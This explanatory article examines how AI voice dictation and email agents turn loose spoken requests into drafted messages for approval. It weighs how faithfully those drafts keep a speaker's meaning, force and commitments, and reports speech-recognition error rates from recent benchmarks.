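# How faithfully AI agents turn spoken instructions into written messages for approval

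## What happens between speaking and sending?

People can now tell a phone or computer in loose, everyday speech what they want to say to someone, and let software write the message. The software produces a draft, which is the written message or action it proposes, and a reviewer looks at it before anything is sent. The reviewer is usually also the speaker, the person who gave the instruction and in whose name the message is sent.

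A spoken request becomes a sent message in seven stages: audio capture, speech recognition, clean-up, interpretation, drafting, approval and sending. Each stage works on the output of the one before it, and most lose some of what they receive. Many products merge two or three stages, so the list describes the work involved, not necessarily separate components. Researchers have tended to test the stages individually. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take in speech and act on it, points out that much less work has gone into how the pieces operate together.

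An invented request makes the stages easier to follow. Someone on the way to a train says:

> Tell Priya the report's, um, basically done, I'll try and get it to her Thursday, no, Friday, as long as Sam sends the figures. And say sorry it's late, but don't make a big thing of it.

### From sound to transcript

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into thousands of numbers a second. At this point the recording still contains nearly everything that could be heard, including the words, the pitch and loudness of the voice, pauses, sighs and traffic noise. If a lorry drowns out a word, later stages can't recover it, though they may well fill the gap with something plausible.

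Speech recognition software turns audio into words by matching short stretches of sound against patterns from a large body of recorded speech. It weighs the candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, then outputs the most likely sequence as plain text. Even a good transcript is "an imperfect record of what was heard" (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026, *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*). It omits pitch, loudness and timing, which linguists call prosody. Xu and colleagues count this loss among the drawbacks of the conventional design, in which separate programs pass text to one another. A plain transcript also holds only one version of the sentence. If the software rated "Sam" only slightly more likely than "Pam", the transcript reads "Sam" with no mark of doubt, whereas some older dialogue systems also passed on the alternatives.

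Some newer models process the sound directly, without a transcript, so they can keep cues that plain text drops. But according to Xu and colleagues, their decisions are harder to see, because a single model may not leave the intermediate text that an engineer can inspect in a chain of separate programs.

The system also has to determine when the speaker has finished. A pause after "Thursday" could look like the end of the request, and a system that started work there would have the wrong day. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish the moment speech seems to have stopped from the moment the system has enough evidence to act on one reading of it, which they call the commitment boundary. A reading is provisional and easy to revise until this boundary, after which a plan, a stored record or a request ready to run depends on that reading.

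### Clean-up

Raw transcripts of casual speech are tiring to read, so most current products clean them up by automatically removing fillers, repetitions and self-corrections, often with some rewording. A light clean-up of the Priya request might remove the "um" and any sign that the speaker first said Thursday, leaving: "Tell Priya the report's basically done. I'll try and get it to her Friday, as long as Sam sends the figures. And say sorry it's late, but don't make a big thing of it."

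A language model now does much of this work. It is a program that uses patterns learned from an enormous body of writing to calculate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Repeating that calculation produces sentences, and further training makes the program respond to requests. The same kind of program can delete an "um", reword a paragraph or write a whole email, so the technology itself sets no boundary between tidying a speaker's words and writing new ones.

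Google's Rambler, a voice feature of its Gboard keyboard for Android phones, sits close to that line. Brooks (2026), in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, announced it on 12 May 2026 and said it would "take the important parts, then fit them all together into a concise message". Choosing the important parts requires a judgement about meaning. According to Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, the model behind Rambler converts raw audio "directly into accurate, polished, formatted text". Recognition and clean-up can therefore happen in a single step, without producing a word-for-word transcript. The model handles corrections like the one in the Priya request; the technology news site 9to5Google gives the example "let's meet Tuesday—no, Wednesday".

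The sample code in Google's *Audio transcription* shows that the model also has a "verbatim" setting for developers, so Google could have built Rambler differently. Rambler's users can switch back to the older voice typing, which Gboard labels "Standard". They may also get less rewriting without choosing it. A Google representative confirmed for Android Authority's *Gboard Rambler has a usage limit* (2026) that Rambler falls back to an offline mode with only basic clean-up once a user reaches a cap. The same sentence can therefore come out differently on the same phone late in a day of heavy use.

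Wispr Flow, a dictation app for phones and computers, cleans up speech with a layer called Smart Formatting. According to a company help page updated on 2 November 2026, it removes fillers, false starts and repetitions "unless they add clear meaning". It also changes "gonna" to "going to", starts a new paragraph when the topic changes, and formats implied lists, dropping the spoken "first" and "finally". In messaging apps, the user's chosen style determines whether it keeps the last full stop. Smart Formatting is always on in Android, and the company acknowledges that it can mistake meaningful words for filler.

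Microsoft's more modest version, a Windows feature for Copilot+ PCs called fluid dictation, corrects grammar, punctuation and filler words as the user speaks. According to Microsoft's *Fluid dictation*, the feature uses small language models that run on the computer itself, and it is on by default.

### Dictation and spoken instruction

The system then has to work out whether the speaker is dictating or giving an instruction. In dictation, the speaker wants their words to appear in the text, so a good dictation tool stays close to them. When giving an instruction, the speaker describes what the text should do and leaves the wording open, so the tool has to depart from the spoken words.

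People mix the two when they speak, and the Priya request switches between them several times. "Tell Priya" is an instruction. "The report's basically done" could go into the message nearly as it stands. "I'll try and get it to her" also belongs in the message, but "her" has to become "you". "Say sorry it's late" asks for an apology that the agent has to word. "Don't make a big thing of it" describes how the apology should sound and doesn't belong in the message itself.

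Older software made users keep dictation and commands separate. On Chromebooks, users wait for their spoken text to clear from the box before they say a command, according to Google's *Type text with your voice*. Gboard's earlier voice typing responded to commands such as "delete" and "clear" in the middle of dictation, as Google's *Use advanced voice typing features* explains, but such commands are short and predictable. Even these can be ambiguous. Wispr Flow turns the spoken word "comma" into a punctuation mark unless the speaker is clearly talking about a comma.

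Rambler drops the separation between dictation and commands. The same microphone button takes in the message and any request to change it, and users phrase those requests however they like. *Pixel 11's Gboard Rambler is prompt-based, rather than real-time* (Li, 2026) compares the experience to prompting a chatbot. This design is convenient, but the software can mistake one kind of speech for the other. In *Gboard's Rambler Rewrites Your Intent*, Brunelle describes dictating rough notes on dog walks and ending one paragraph with a reminder to himself, "Provide citations." Rambler once turned this into a polite request for citations and once into "(Smith, 2023)", a made-up reference. This is one user's account, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

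### Drafting

When the speech is an instruction, a language model writes the message from the cleaned-up request and whatever else the product supplies. Write with Voice, a feature of the email program Superhuman, writes the email in what the company calls the user's tone and fills in the recipient and subject line from the speech. Superhuman's *Write with AI* invites users to "say what you want the email to convey" and states that this is not traditional dictation. Google's Docs Live can also draw on the user's email, stored files and chats, as well as the web, while it writes, according to Android Authority's *You can now talk your way through Gmail, Docs, and Keep* (2026). A sentence in such a draft may come from the speaker, from an old email, or from patterns the model learned from similar documents, and the finished text does not show which.

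What drafting discards is the speaker's wording. For the Priya request, the result might be:

> Dear Priya, I sincerely apologise for the delay. The report is complete and I will send it to you on Friday. Please let me know if you would like to schedule a call to discuss it.

### Approval and sending

An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, such as an email program, as well as write text. To send an email, its language model writes a structured request specifying the mail program, recipient, subject and text, and ordinary software carries it out. OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, works this way when a user connects a mailbox. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* explains that, with the right permissions, it can search messages, read them in full, look up people and send mail. Choosing the right tool is easier than getting the whole request right. In one published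 report that Negi and colleagues audited, a voice system scored 82.5% on tool choice, by a measure that penalises both wrong and missing picks, but only 33.0% of its requests were exactly right.

Most agents that send email first show the draft and wait for the reviewer to accept it. With Alexa+, Amazon's assistant, the user says "Email", a contact's name and the message, and then has to "review the draft and confirm to send", according to Amazon's *Using Email to Contacts with Alexa+*. Superhuman makes accepting a draft and sending it separate steps. ChatGPT shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action, with buttons such as Allow and Deny. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review. Some personal accounts also get an "Always allow" button, which stops the prompts for later actions of the supported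 kinds, but OpenAI withholds it for actions that require additional safety review.

The approval card does not necessarily show the reviewer the message. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter clicked "Details" to read the exact email, then clicked "Allow". He used the web version and apparently typed his request, but the card is tied to the action, so it would presumably look much the same after a spoken request.

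Rambler, Wispr Flow and fluid dictation don't show an approval card. They put the text in the message field, and the speaker approves it by tapping send.

Once the message is sent, Priya sees only a recipient line, a subject and three sentences, without the spoken request behind them. Researchers seldom follow a spoken request this far. Of the 91 evaluations of voice systems that Negi and colleagues examined, 13 checked what the system had done or changed outside the conversation.

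### Where the original words go

A reviewer needs the original request to check whether a draft matches it. Judging by their makers' descriptions and early reviews, none of the five products shows the spoken words beside the draft by default.

| Product | What the reviewer sees | What happens to the original words |
|---|---|---|
| Rambler | Finished text, after tapping a checkmark | After a spoken edit, the user can undo it or open the original transcript, as Droid Life reports |
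| Wispr Flow | Formatted text in the app where the user is writing | Error reports to the maker include original, formatted and pasted versions; Wispr Flow describes no side-by-side view |
| Windows fluid dictation | Corrected text in the text box | Saying "Revert" or "Undo that" brings them back in place of the correction, according to Microsoft |
| Superhuman's Write with Voice | A draft email | Superhuman describes no display of them |
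| ChatGPT with a connected mailbox | A card, with the exact email behind "Details" | The card covers the app and the proposed action, as OpenAI describes it |

The Rambler entry needs care because two accounts of the feature seem to conflict. Brunelle complains that it offers no preview or comparison, while Droid Life, a site for Android users, found a way to view "the full transcript of the original" after asking for an edit. Both can be right if the transcript appears only after an edit, and it is unclear whether "original" means the words as spoken or the first tidied version. Few people have been able to check, since Google still officially limited Rambler to its Pixel 11 phones in mid-October 2026, as Pathak (2026) notes in *How to add the Pixel 11's Rambler feature to your Android phone*.

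Rambler can't show the finished text while the user is still speaking, because it needs the whole utterance before it can produce anything. A late "no, Friday" changes what came earlier. But it could still show the raw words. The phone maker Nothing has demonstrated a tool that displays them as the user speaks and deletes them when the polished version is ready, and 9to5Google's *Pixel 11’s ‘Rambler’ voice-to-text is a game-changer* urges Google to copy it. Gboard gives users more control over rewrites of typed text. When a user asks it to rephrase something already on the screen, it replaces the old text only after the user taps "Use this", according to Google's *Use writing tools with Gboard*.

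Without the words on screen, the speaker has to check from memory. In Tom's Guide's *I wrote and edited this article with Pixel 11's 'Rambler' dictation feature*, the reporter says he found himself trying to memorise what he had just said while working out what to say next.

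## What counts as a faithful draft?

A reviewer can compare a draft with what the speaker said, what the speaker meant, or what the speaker would want to say after thinking it over. These three standards usually lead to the same judgment, but they lead to different ones when the speaker makes a mistake.

### Words, meaning and second thoughts

Suppose someone says, "Tell Tom I'll meet him at the clinic on Tuesday," but their calendar has the appointment on Wednesday. If the speaker misspoke, a draft that follows their words will say Tuesday, while one that follows their meaning will say Wednesday. If they have also forgotten a job interview on Wednesday, then on reflection they would want a third message, telling Tom that they can't come at all.

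*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes similar distinctions for AI systems in general. The possible aims it distinguishes include doing what a person instructs, what the person intends, and what the person would want if they were rational and informed.

Following the speaker's words alone works for dictation but little else. In the Priya request, the speaker says both Thursday and Friday but means only Friday. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that agents need to discard any decision based on words the speaker has since replaced.

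Drafting what the speaker would want on reflection has the opposite problem. *Position* (2024), a paper on aligning AI with people, notes that intentions may be irrational, misinformed or harmful. But an agent that wrote for a wiser version of the speaker would have to guess at views the speaker hasn't formed. It might conclude, for example, that the speaker would be better off not apologising to Priya.

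The remaining standard is meaning. A faithful draft conveys what the speaker meant, with the same force, and adds nothing of substance. But the agent can't observe meaning. In the clinic example, the speaker may have meant Wednesday and said Tuesday. They may believe the appointment is on Tuesday, and so mean Tuesday, and would arrive at Wednesday only on reflection. Or the clinic may have called that morning to move the appointment, leaving the calendar out of date. The agent hears the same words and sees the same calendar entry in all three cases. If it writes "Wednesday" without telling the speaker, it will sometimes correct a mistake and sometimes send Tom on the wrong day.

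The behaviour rules for language models in *SpecAlign* (2026) suggest a safer approach, in which a model weighs both the literal wording and the underlying intent, avoids pursuing goals in ways the instructions neither state nor imply, and states its assumptions or asks when appropriate. Here, the model could write "Tuesday" and tell the speaker about the calendar entry.

### What an approval step can enforce

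Xu and colleagues also want voice agents to distinguish between an operation they have only prepared and one that someone has authorised. A draft becomes an authorised operation at the approval step.

In principle, the reviewer can check whether a draft says what the speaker meant, because the reviewer is usually the speaker, the only person who knows. A speaker who meant Wednesday can spot "Tuesday" on the screen and fix it. But if the speaker wrongly believes that the appointment is on Tuesday, they will approve the same sentence and send it. They could catch that mistake only if the screen also showed a fact they lacked, such as the calendar entry.

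Checking a draft against the speaker's exact words requires a transcript. The transcript matters most when someone other than the speaker reviews the draft. An assistant who approves messages for a manager can't know directly what the manager meant, so the manager's spoken words are the best evidence available.

Approval is also the speaker's last chance to change a promise alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* points out that people can take back a promise, but the person who received it may have to agree. Once the email is sent, the speaker may need Priya's agreement to change what it promises.

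### Six kinds of error

A draft can depart from the speaker's meaning in several ways. We can compare them using another invented request: "Ask Leo if Dana could cover my Monday shift. And tell him I've done the rota." A faithful draft might read, "Hi Leo, could Dana cover my Monday shift? I've done the rota."

| Error | What goes wrong | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something the speaker wanted conveyed is missing | "Could Dana cover my Monday shift?" |
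| Addition | The draft has something of substance that the speaker neither said nor implied | "I'll take one of her shifts in return." |
| Substitution | A wrong detail replaces the right one | "Could Dana cover my Tuesday shift?" |
| Changed force | A claim, request or promise becomes stronger, weaker or a different kind of act | "Dana needs to cover my Monday shift." |
| Changed tone | The message conveys a different attitude | "Kindly confirm Dana's availability for my Monday shift." |
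| Wrong attribution | A statement, action or promise goes to the wrong person | "Dana has done the rota." |

The categories overlap. Deleting "maybe" from a promise omits a word, but the harm comes from making the promise stronger, so it makes more sense to classify it as changed force. Tone and force often change together, though a message can become colder without committing anyone to anything new.

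Scoring the categories separately seems to help with checking. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model score answers on separate criteria, then trained a small program to combine the scores into one verdict on faithfulness. This averaged 81.6% accuracy across German, French, Spanish and Hindi, with faithful and unfaithful answers given equal weight, compared with 76.7% when the same model was asked for one overall verdict. The answers came from question-answering systems that cite evidence, so the result supports scoring criteria separately more than it supports these particular six categories.

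Researchers who study automatic summaries have an older and simpler scheme. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) gave trained annotators five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by machines and one by a journalist. The annotators marked every stretch of text that the article didn't support, which the researchers called a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. One summary called Sadiq Khan a former London mayor, though he appeared in the article as a likely rival candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the article, such as the first name "Nigel" for the politician Zac Goldsmith.

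Later writers split this into contradicting a source and adding to it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of an article about an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contradicts the article, and a summary that mentions a flood adds to it. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of summaries, but that figure is for systems from 2020.

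Their scheme has no category for omissions, since a summary has to leave things out. More recent work on summaries often doesn't count omissions either. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls a summary faithful if its content follows from the source. By that definition, an email to Priya that reads only "Sorry it's late" is faithful, even though it doesn't tell her when to expect the report.

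### Same topic, different act

"I will send it to you on Friday" promises delivery in a way that "I'll try to get it to you on Friday" does not, though a check for the right report and the right day would pass both. The philosopher J. L. Austin called what a speaker does with an utterance, such as promising, its illocutionary force, or force for short. *Speech Acts* illustrates it with the sentence "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat.

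Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, write most such acts as F(P), where F is the force and P is the content. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same P, namely that the listener will leave, but the F of one is a prediction and the F of the other is an order. They then break F down into seven components:

- the point of the act, which for a promise is to commit the speaker to doing something
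- the strength with which the speaker pursues that point
- any special way of achieving it, such as using one's authority to give a command
- limits on the content, since nobody can promise to have done something last week
- the conditions that the speaker takes for granted
- the state of mind that the act expresses, such as regret in an apology
- the strength of that state of mind.

Two acts have the same force only if they match on all seven.

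Many of the changes that matter in a draft are changes in how strongly something is said. Searle and Vanderveken contrast suggesting that something is true with solemnly swearing to it, and expressing regret with humbly apologising. A draft that turns "sorry it's late" into "I sincerely apologise for the delay" makes the same kind of change. For statements, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, use the term "certainty distortion" when a rewrite meant to keep a text's meaning changes how sure it sounds. They argue that this deserves attention alongside factual accuracy.

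"I'll try" can be read as a weak promise to deliver the report or as a full promise to do something smaller, which is to make an effort. In the notation, the first reading differs from "I will" in F and the second differs in P. Priya doesn't need to settle which is right, because a speaker who works hard but still delivers the report on Monday has kept to "I'll try" and would have broken "I will".

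The conditions a speaker takes for granted matter just as much. According to Searle and Vanderveken, anyone who makes a promise presupposes that they can keep it, so it is inconsistent to promise something while denying that one can do it. The speaker in the Priya example said they need Sam's figures. A draft that leaves Sam out implies that the speaker can deliver the report with or without those figures.

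The words "as long as" can also make the promise itself conditional. Searle and Vanderveken distinguish a promise or bet about a conditional statement from one that takes effect only if a condition is met. Their example of the second kind is a bet that the Republicans will win if Carter is the next Democratic candidate. If Carter isn't the candidate, nobody wins or loses. On this reading, the speaker's promise about Friday has no effect until Sam sends the figures.

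A false statement and an unwanted promise also cause different problems. *Speech Acts* explains why with two shopping lists, an example adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the trolley, the detective has to change the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper has to change what is in the trolley. "The report is complete" works like the detective's list, so if it is false, the speaker can correct the sentence. "I will send it to you on Friday" works like the shopper's list, so the speaker has to send the report on Friday. It is a commitment, meaning a promise, offer, acceptance or admission that others may hold the speaker to.

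### Who wrote it, and who has to stand by it

The speaker has to keep a promise even if the software chose its words. *Forms of Talk*, by the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), provides terms for this kind of arrangement by dividing the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the sounds, the author selects the sentiments and the words, and the principal is the person "who is committed to what the words say". *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) gives the example of a government statement that a press secretary reads out. Its author may be a speechwriter and its principal the head of state.

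In dictation, the speaker is both author and principal. When the speaker gives an instruction instead, the software does much of the author's work, but the speaker is still the principal. Goffman observed that people commonly assume one person fills all three roles. Priya is likely to assume the same, since she can't tell from the email that the speaker never chose the word "sincerely".

A draft can also misattribute words in a less obvious way, by changing whom the speaker is speaking for. Goffman wrote that people speak in particular capacities, and often as part of a "we". If a draft turns "I'll try" into "we will", it commits a team or a company, which the speaker may have no authority to do. The grading instructions for agent-written email replies in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) treat commitments beyond the granted authority as a violation separate from unsuitable tone.

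A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or promise, such as "maybe", "I'll try" or "basically". Goffman noted that hedges like "I think" and "I hope" put some distance between people and what they declare. An agent that removes a hedge is deciding how firmly the principal stands behind the sentence, even if the edit looks like a small improvement in style.

### When an addition is legitimate

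Almost any written message needs words the speaker didn't say, such as an email's greeting and subject line. If every such word counted as an error, almost no draft would be faithful.

Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, would measure additions as the share of ideas in a system's record of a message that the sender never supplied. That would catch inventions, but someone still has to decide which ideas are new. Maynez and colleagues left out paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source, which is a sensible start. For a message, two questions settle most cases:

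1. Does the item follow from what the speaker said, together with plain facts such as today's date? If it does, it belongs in the draft.
2. If it doesn't follow, would it change what the recipient believes, expects or could hold the speaker to? If it would, the agent should leave it out or ask. If it wouldn't, it is packaging.

The greeting "Hi Priya" adds no content to the message. If the speaker says "Friday" on Monday 7 December 2026, the agent can infer "Friday 11 December". If the speaker says "next Friday", some people would understand the 11th and others the 18th, so putting a date in the draft would hide the agent's guess. "Let me know if you have any questions" is a borderline case, but most readers treat it as a formula.

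Suppose the agent finds in the speaker's mailbox that they were ill last week, and gives this as the reason for the delay. The sentence is true, and Maynez and colleagues argued that true background knowledge is acceptable in a summary if it makes the summary better. But truth isn't enough in a message, because the speaker may not want Priya to know about the illness. She would also have no way to tell that the agent, not the speaker, had chosen to mention it.

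The hardest cases to judge depend on what the speaker implied. In a study by Koupaee and colleagues, professional linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries. Of these, 131 (about 17%) were faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. In 29% of those ambiguous sentences, the ambiguity came from an unstated inference. In one example, an article reports that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary adds that they jumped in. Readers can disagree about such a sentence, but with a draft, the speaker can usually settle the question if they notice that the agent made an inference.

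### Scoring the Priya draft

The earlier draft to Priya read:

> Dear Priya, I sincerely apologise for the delay. The report is complete and I will send it to you on Friday. Please let me know if you would like to schedule a call to discuss it.

One way to score it is to list what the speaker wanted to convey and check each item. The request contains six intentions.

| What the speaker wanted | What the draft has | Result |
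|---|---|---|
| The report is nearly done | "The report is complete" | Lost: changed force |
| The speaker will try | "I will send it" | Lost: changed force |
| Friday | "on Friday" | Kept |
| It depends on Sam's figures | Nothing | Lost: omission |
| An apology | "I sincerely apologise" | Kept |
| Keep the apology light | "sincerely" | Lost: changed tone |

The share of intentions that the draft preserves is called recall. Here it is 2/6, or 33%.

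Recall doesn't show what the draft adds, so the second step is to check whether the request supports each unit of the draft. If we leave out the greeting as packaging, the draft also has six units: an apology, the strength of that apology, the claim that the report is complete, a firm promise, Friday, and the offer of a call. The request supports only the apology and Friday. Precision, the share of the draft's units that the request supports, is therefore also 2/6.

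The offer of a call is the only wholly new item, and it can create an obligation even though it may look like mere politeness. Searle and Vanderveken analyse an offer as a promise that becomes binding when the other person accepts it. If Priya replies "Yes please, tomorrow at ten?", the speaker is committed to a call they never mentioned.

Recall and precision match here by coincidence. The email that reads only "Sorry it's late" contains an apology and keeps it light. The request supports both units, so the email's precision is 2/2, but its recall is still 2/6.

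The scores also depend on how finely the request is divided. If "apologise" and "keep it light" count as one intention, a light apology, there are five intentions. A strict judge would then find only Friday preserved and give a recall of 1/5, while a lenient judge would accept the heavy apology and give 2/5. Scoring also requires knowing what the speaker meant. Rafi and colleagues address this by starting from an existing document and having an expert play its author. For a spoken request, a researcher could ask the speaker to list their intentions before seeing the draft.

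Counting every item equally creates a bigger problem. Compare two better drafts:

> **Draft A:** Hi Priya, the report's nearly done. I'll try to get it to you on Friday, as long as Sam sends the figures. I sincerely apologise for the delay.

> **Draft B:** Hi Priya, sorry it's late! The report's nearly done and I'll try to get it to you on Friday.

Draft A loses only the light touch, and Draft B loses only the condition about Sam, so both have a recall of 5/6. Draft B has higher precision, at 5/5 against 5/6, because everything in it has support. Yet most people in the speaker's position would probably rather send Draft A. Its heavy apology is a little embarrassing, but Draft B doesn't tell Priya that Friday depends on Sam, so she may make plans that rely on Friday.

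Equal weights also hide errors that add up. In the original draft, "complete", "I will" and the missing condition all make the report sound more certain to arrive on Friday. Even the correct "Friday" adds to the problem, because it is now the date of a promise the speaker didn't make. Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Talk2Agent* that, for spoken computer tasks, a score based on each task's own grading rules correlated more strongly with success (0.466) than an equally weighted score did (0.349). An email to Priya has no such rules, so the scorer has to judge how much each error could harm her and the speaker.

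## How often does speech recognition lose what was asked?

Speech recognition has the same problem with equal weights. Its standard measure, word error rate, adds up three kinds of mistake and divides the total by the number of words the speaker actually said:

> word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

Suppose someone says, "Tell Marcus I can't come to the budget meeting on Thursday, and I'll send him my notes the night before." If the transcript has "the notes" instead of "my notes", one of the 20 words is wrong and the word error rate is 5%. If it has "can" instead of "can't", the rate is also 5%, but Marcus will expect the speaker at the meeting, and nothing else in the sentence reveals the mistake.

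Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, give the similar example of "depart at fifteen" becoming "depart at fifty". Their measure grades errors by whether they affect only the wording, change how a listener interprets the message, or change the outcome. On that scale, "the notes" belongs at the bottom and "can" at the top. But word error rate is still the standard measure, so much of the evidence is reported that way.

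Current systems get most words right when someone speaks clearly in a quiet room. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) had one member of their team read 106 prepared messages aloud, and played the recordings to eleven recognition systems in October and early November 2026. Word error rates on the messages recorded in a quiet room ranged from 3.7% to 9.8%, measured against what the reader actually said. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, the model behind Rambler, had the lowest rate. Some of these errors are harmless, because the researchers counted "seven" for "7" as a mistake. The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software, but they have published the English recordings and transcripts, so others can check the scores.

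At an error rate of 5%, the 37 words of the Priya request would contain about two errors. Much of the request's meaning depends on six of those words: "Priya", "basically", "try", "Friday", "Sam" and "don't". If each had an independent 5% chance of being transcribed wrongly, the chance of at least one error among the six would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. This is only a rough estimate, because real errors tend to cluster and some words are harder to recognize than others.

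### Whispers, noise and missing endings

People may also lower their voices when they talk to their phones on trains or in shared offices. In the same tests, Zoom's recogniser and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had similar error rates on speech in a quiet room, at 7.4% and 7.3%, this time measured against the message the reader meant to send. On whispered messages, the error rate was 34.7% for Zoom's system and 8.8% for OpenAI's. Almost all of the difference came from words that Zoom's system left out.

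The whispered set had only 16 messages, so the team repeated the test with recordings of 107 people reading the same passage in a whisper. The four systems that had dropped many whispered words before, including Zoom, again lost between 7% and 31% of them, while six others lost under 2%. For one of the four, the main cause was a speech detector in the team's own set-up, which discarded whispers before they reached the model.

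Two systems from the company AssemblyAI dropped at least the last three words from 4 of the 16 whispered messages. As Mansoor and colleagues point out, a cut-off ending leaves no visible gap in the text. If the Priya request had ended with "as long as Sam sends the figures", losing those seven words would have left a promise that looked complete.

Speech recognition is even less accurate with background conversation. With a distant microphone and several people talking nearby, the systems had word error rates of 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because they left out words.

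### Negatives, numbers and names

Speech recognition is no more reliable on the words that matter most, such as negations and numbers, than on other words, and it is much worse on numbers. *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026) checked nine recognition systems against hand-corrected transcripts of 27 German survey interviews. When the software first split the recordings at silences, the systems got 7% to 10% of all words wrong or left them out. They did slightly worse on negation words such as *nicht* ("not") and *kein* ("no"), missing 7% to 13%, and they missed 13% to 27% of number words.

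The systems also missed many very short answers, typically 13% to 23% of one-word lines, which were mostly *ja*, *nein* or a point on a rating scale. Most of the set-ups that split the recordings first missed at most 1% of lines with ten or more words. An assistant that asks "Shall I send it?" could therefore miss the speaker's "No". The systems were all freely downloadable models working on German, so the exact rates may differ for commercial products in English.

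Names, numbers and addresses make up few of the words in a message, so errors in them barely affect the word error rate. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, one system got names right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, but this added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate.

*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 speech recognition set-ups on 300 recordings of workplace speech from 85 people, containing 1,482 details such as phone numbers, dates and email addresses. The best set-up preserved 91.8% of the details, but it got every detail right in only 68.7% of recordings. The median score was 63% for email addresses and 55% for postal addresses. Word error rate was a poor guide to these results, as the set-up with the lowest rate, 4.3%, came twelfth at preserving details. The speakers read from scripts in a deliberate dictation style and said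 symbols aloud, which people talking casually might not do.

Current voice agents often fail to correct a misheard detail, even though they could ask the speaker to repeat or spell it. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested agents that call a simulated customer to collect missing information. A text agent completed all 200 tasks. Four voice versions succeeded on 14% to 41% of tasks under all three test conditions: an ordinary call, a noisy one and one with interruptions. Across the four, the success rate was 60% for dates, 47% for phone numbers, 30% for people's names, 10% for postal addresses and 8% for email addresses.

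When the agents checked a wrong value with the caller, they corrected it only 24% to 37% of the time. Instructions on exactly how to spell, read back and confirm each value raised the overall success rate by 14 to 31 percentage points and made calls 21 to 28 seconds longer. A messaging app can avoid some of these errors by picking the recipient from the speaker's contacts, but this doesn't prevent errors in an address or an unfamiliar name inside the message.

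### From a wrong word to a failed task

An agent may succeed even if the transcript contains a wrong word, so letting it act on the transcript is a more direct test. Talk2Agent, a set of tests that Chiba and colleagues released in September 2026, takes this approach with almost 32 hours of human speech. Ten people recorded each of 60 command-line tasks from the WildClawBench collection, and five recorded each of 351 desktop tasks from the OSWorld collection.

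The researchers broke each WildClawBench task into intentions, the smallest parts of the instruction that the task's grader scores separately. This gave 549 intentions, or about nine per task. A language model then compared each transcript with the list and labelled each intention as retained, changed, omitted or unresolved. Changed and omitted intentions counted as lost.

The researchers weighted the losses by applying the task's own grading rules to the intentions that survived. They subtracted any points that didn't depend on the instruction, then divided the result by the points available if every intention had survived. Suppose a grader gives 60 points for saving a file under the right name and 40 for the right heading, but no points if the name is wrong. A transcript that loses the heading scores 60%, while one that loses the name scores zero, even though each keeps one of the two intentions.

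The researchers also ran the tasks. The table shows how often the agents succeeded with different inputs. Whisper is a recognition model from OpenAI that anyone can download, and Parakeet is a similar model from NVIDIA.

| Input | OSWorld | WildClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original written instruction | 61.8% | 40.8% |
| Script for speaking, given as text | Not reported | 36.4% |
| Speech through Whisper | 56.1% | Not reported |
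| Speech through Parakeet | 56.3% | 24.2% |
| Speech through Gemini | 58.9% | 40.8% |

On OSWorld, speech lowered the success rate by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the recogniser. On WildClawBench, the success rate with Parakeet was far below that with the original text, but part of the gap came from rewording the instructions for speech, which alone lowered the rate to 36.4%. A fairer estimate of the drop due to Parakeet is about 12 points. With Gemini, the success rate matched that of the original text, which suggests that a good recogniser can preserve nearly everything the agent needs.

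Word accuracy was a weak guide to whether a particular task would succeed. It accounted for about 5% of the variation in success (a correlation of 0.22), compared with about 22% for the grader-based measure (0.47). Both correlations were higher when comparing average results across ten input methods, at 0.51 for word accuracy and 0.87 for the grader-based measure. A buyer choosing a recogniser can therefore learn something from its word error rate, but little about whether a particular request came through intact.

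Even the grader-based measure doesn't account for transcription errors that the agent repairs. With Parakeet, transcripts kept only 7.7% of the available value on the 50 tasks used for this comparison, yet the agent's success rate was 22.6%. The agent presumably repaired some errors, for example by finding the correct file name on the computer. An agent writing to Priya could similarly correct a name using the contact list, but it would have nothing to check "can" against.

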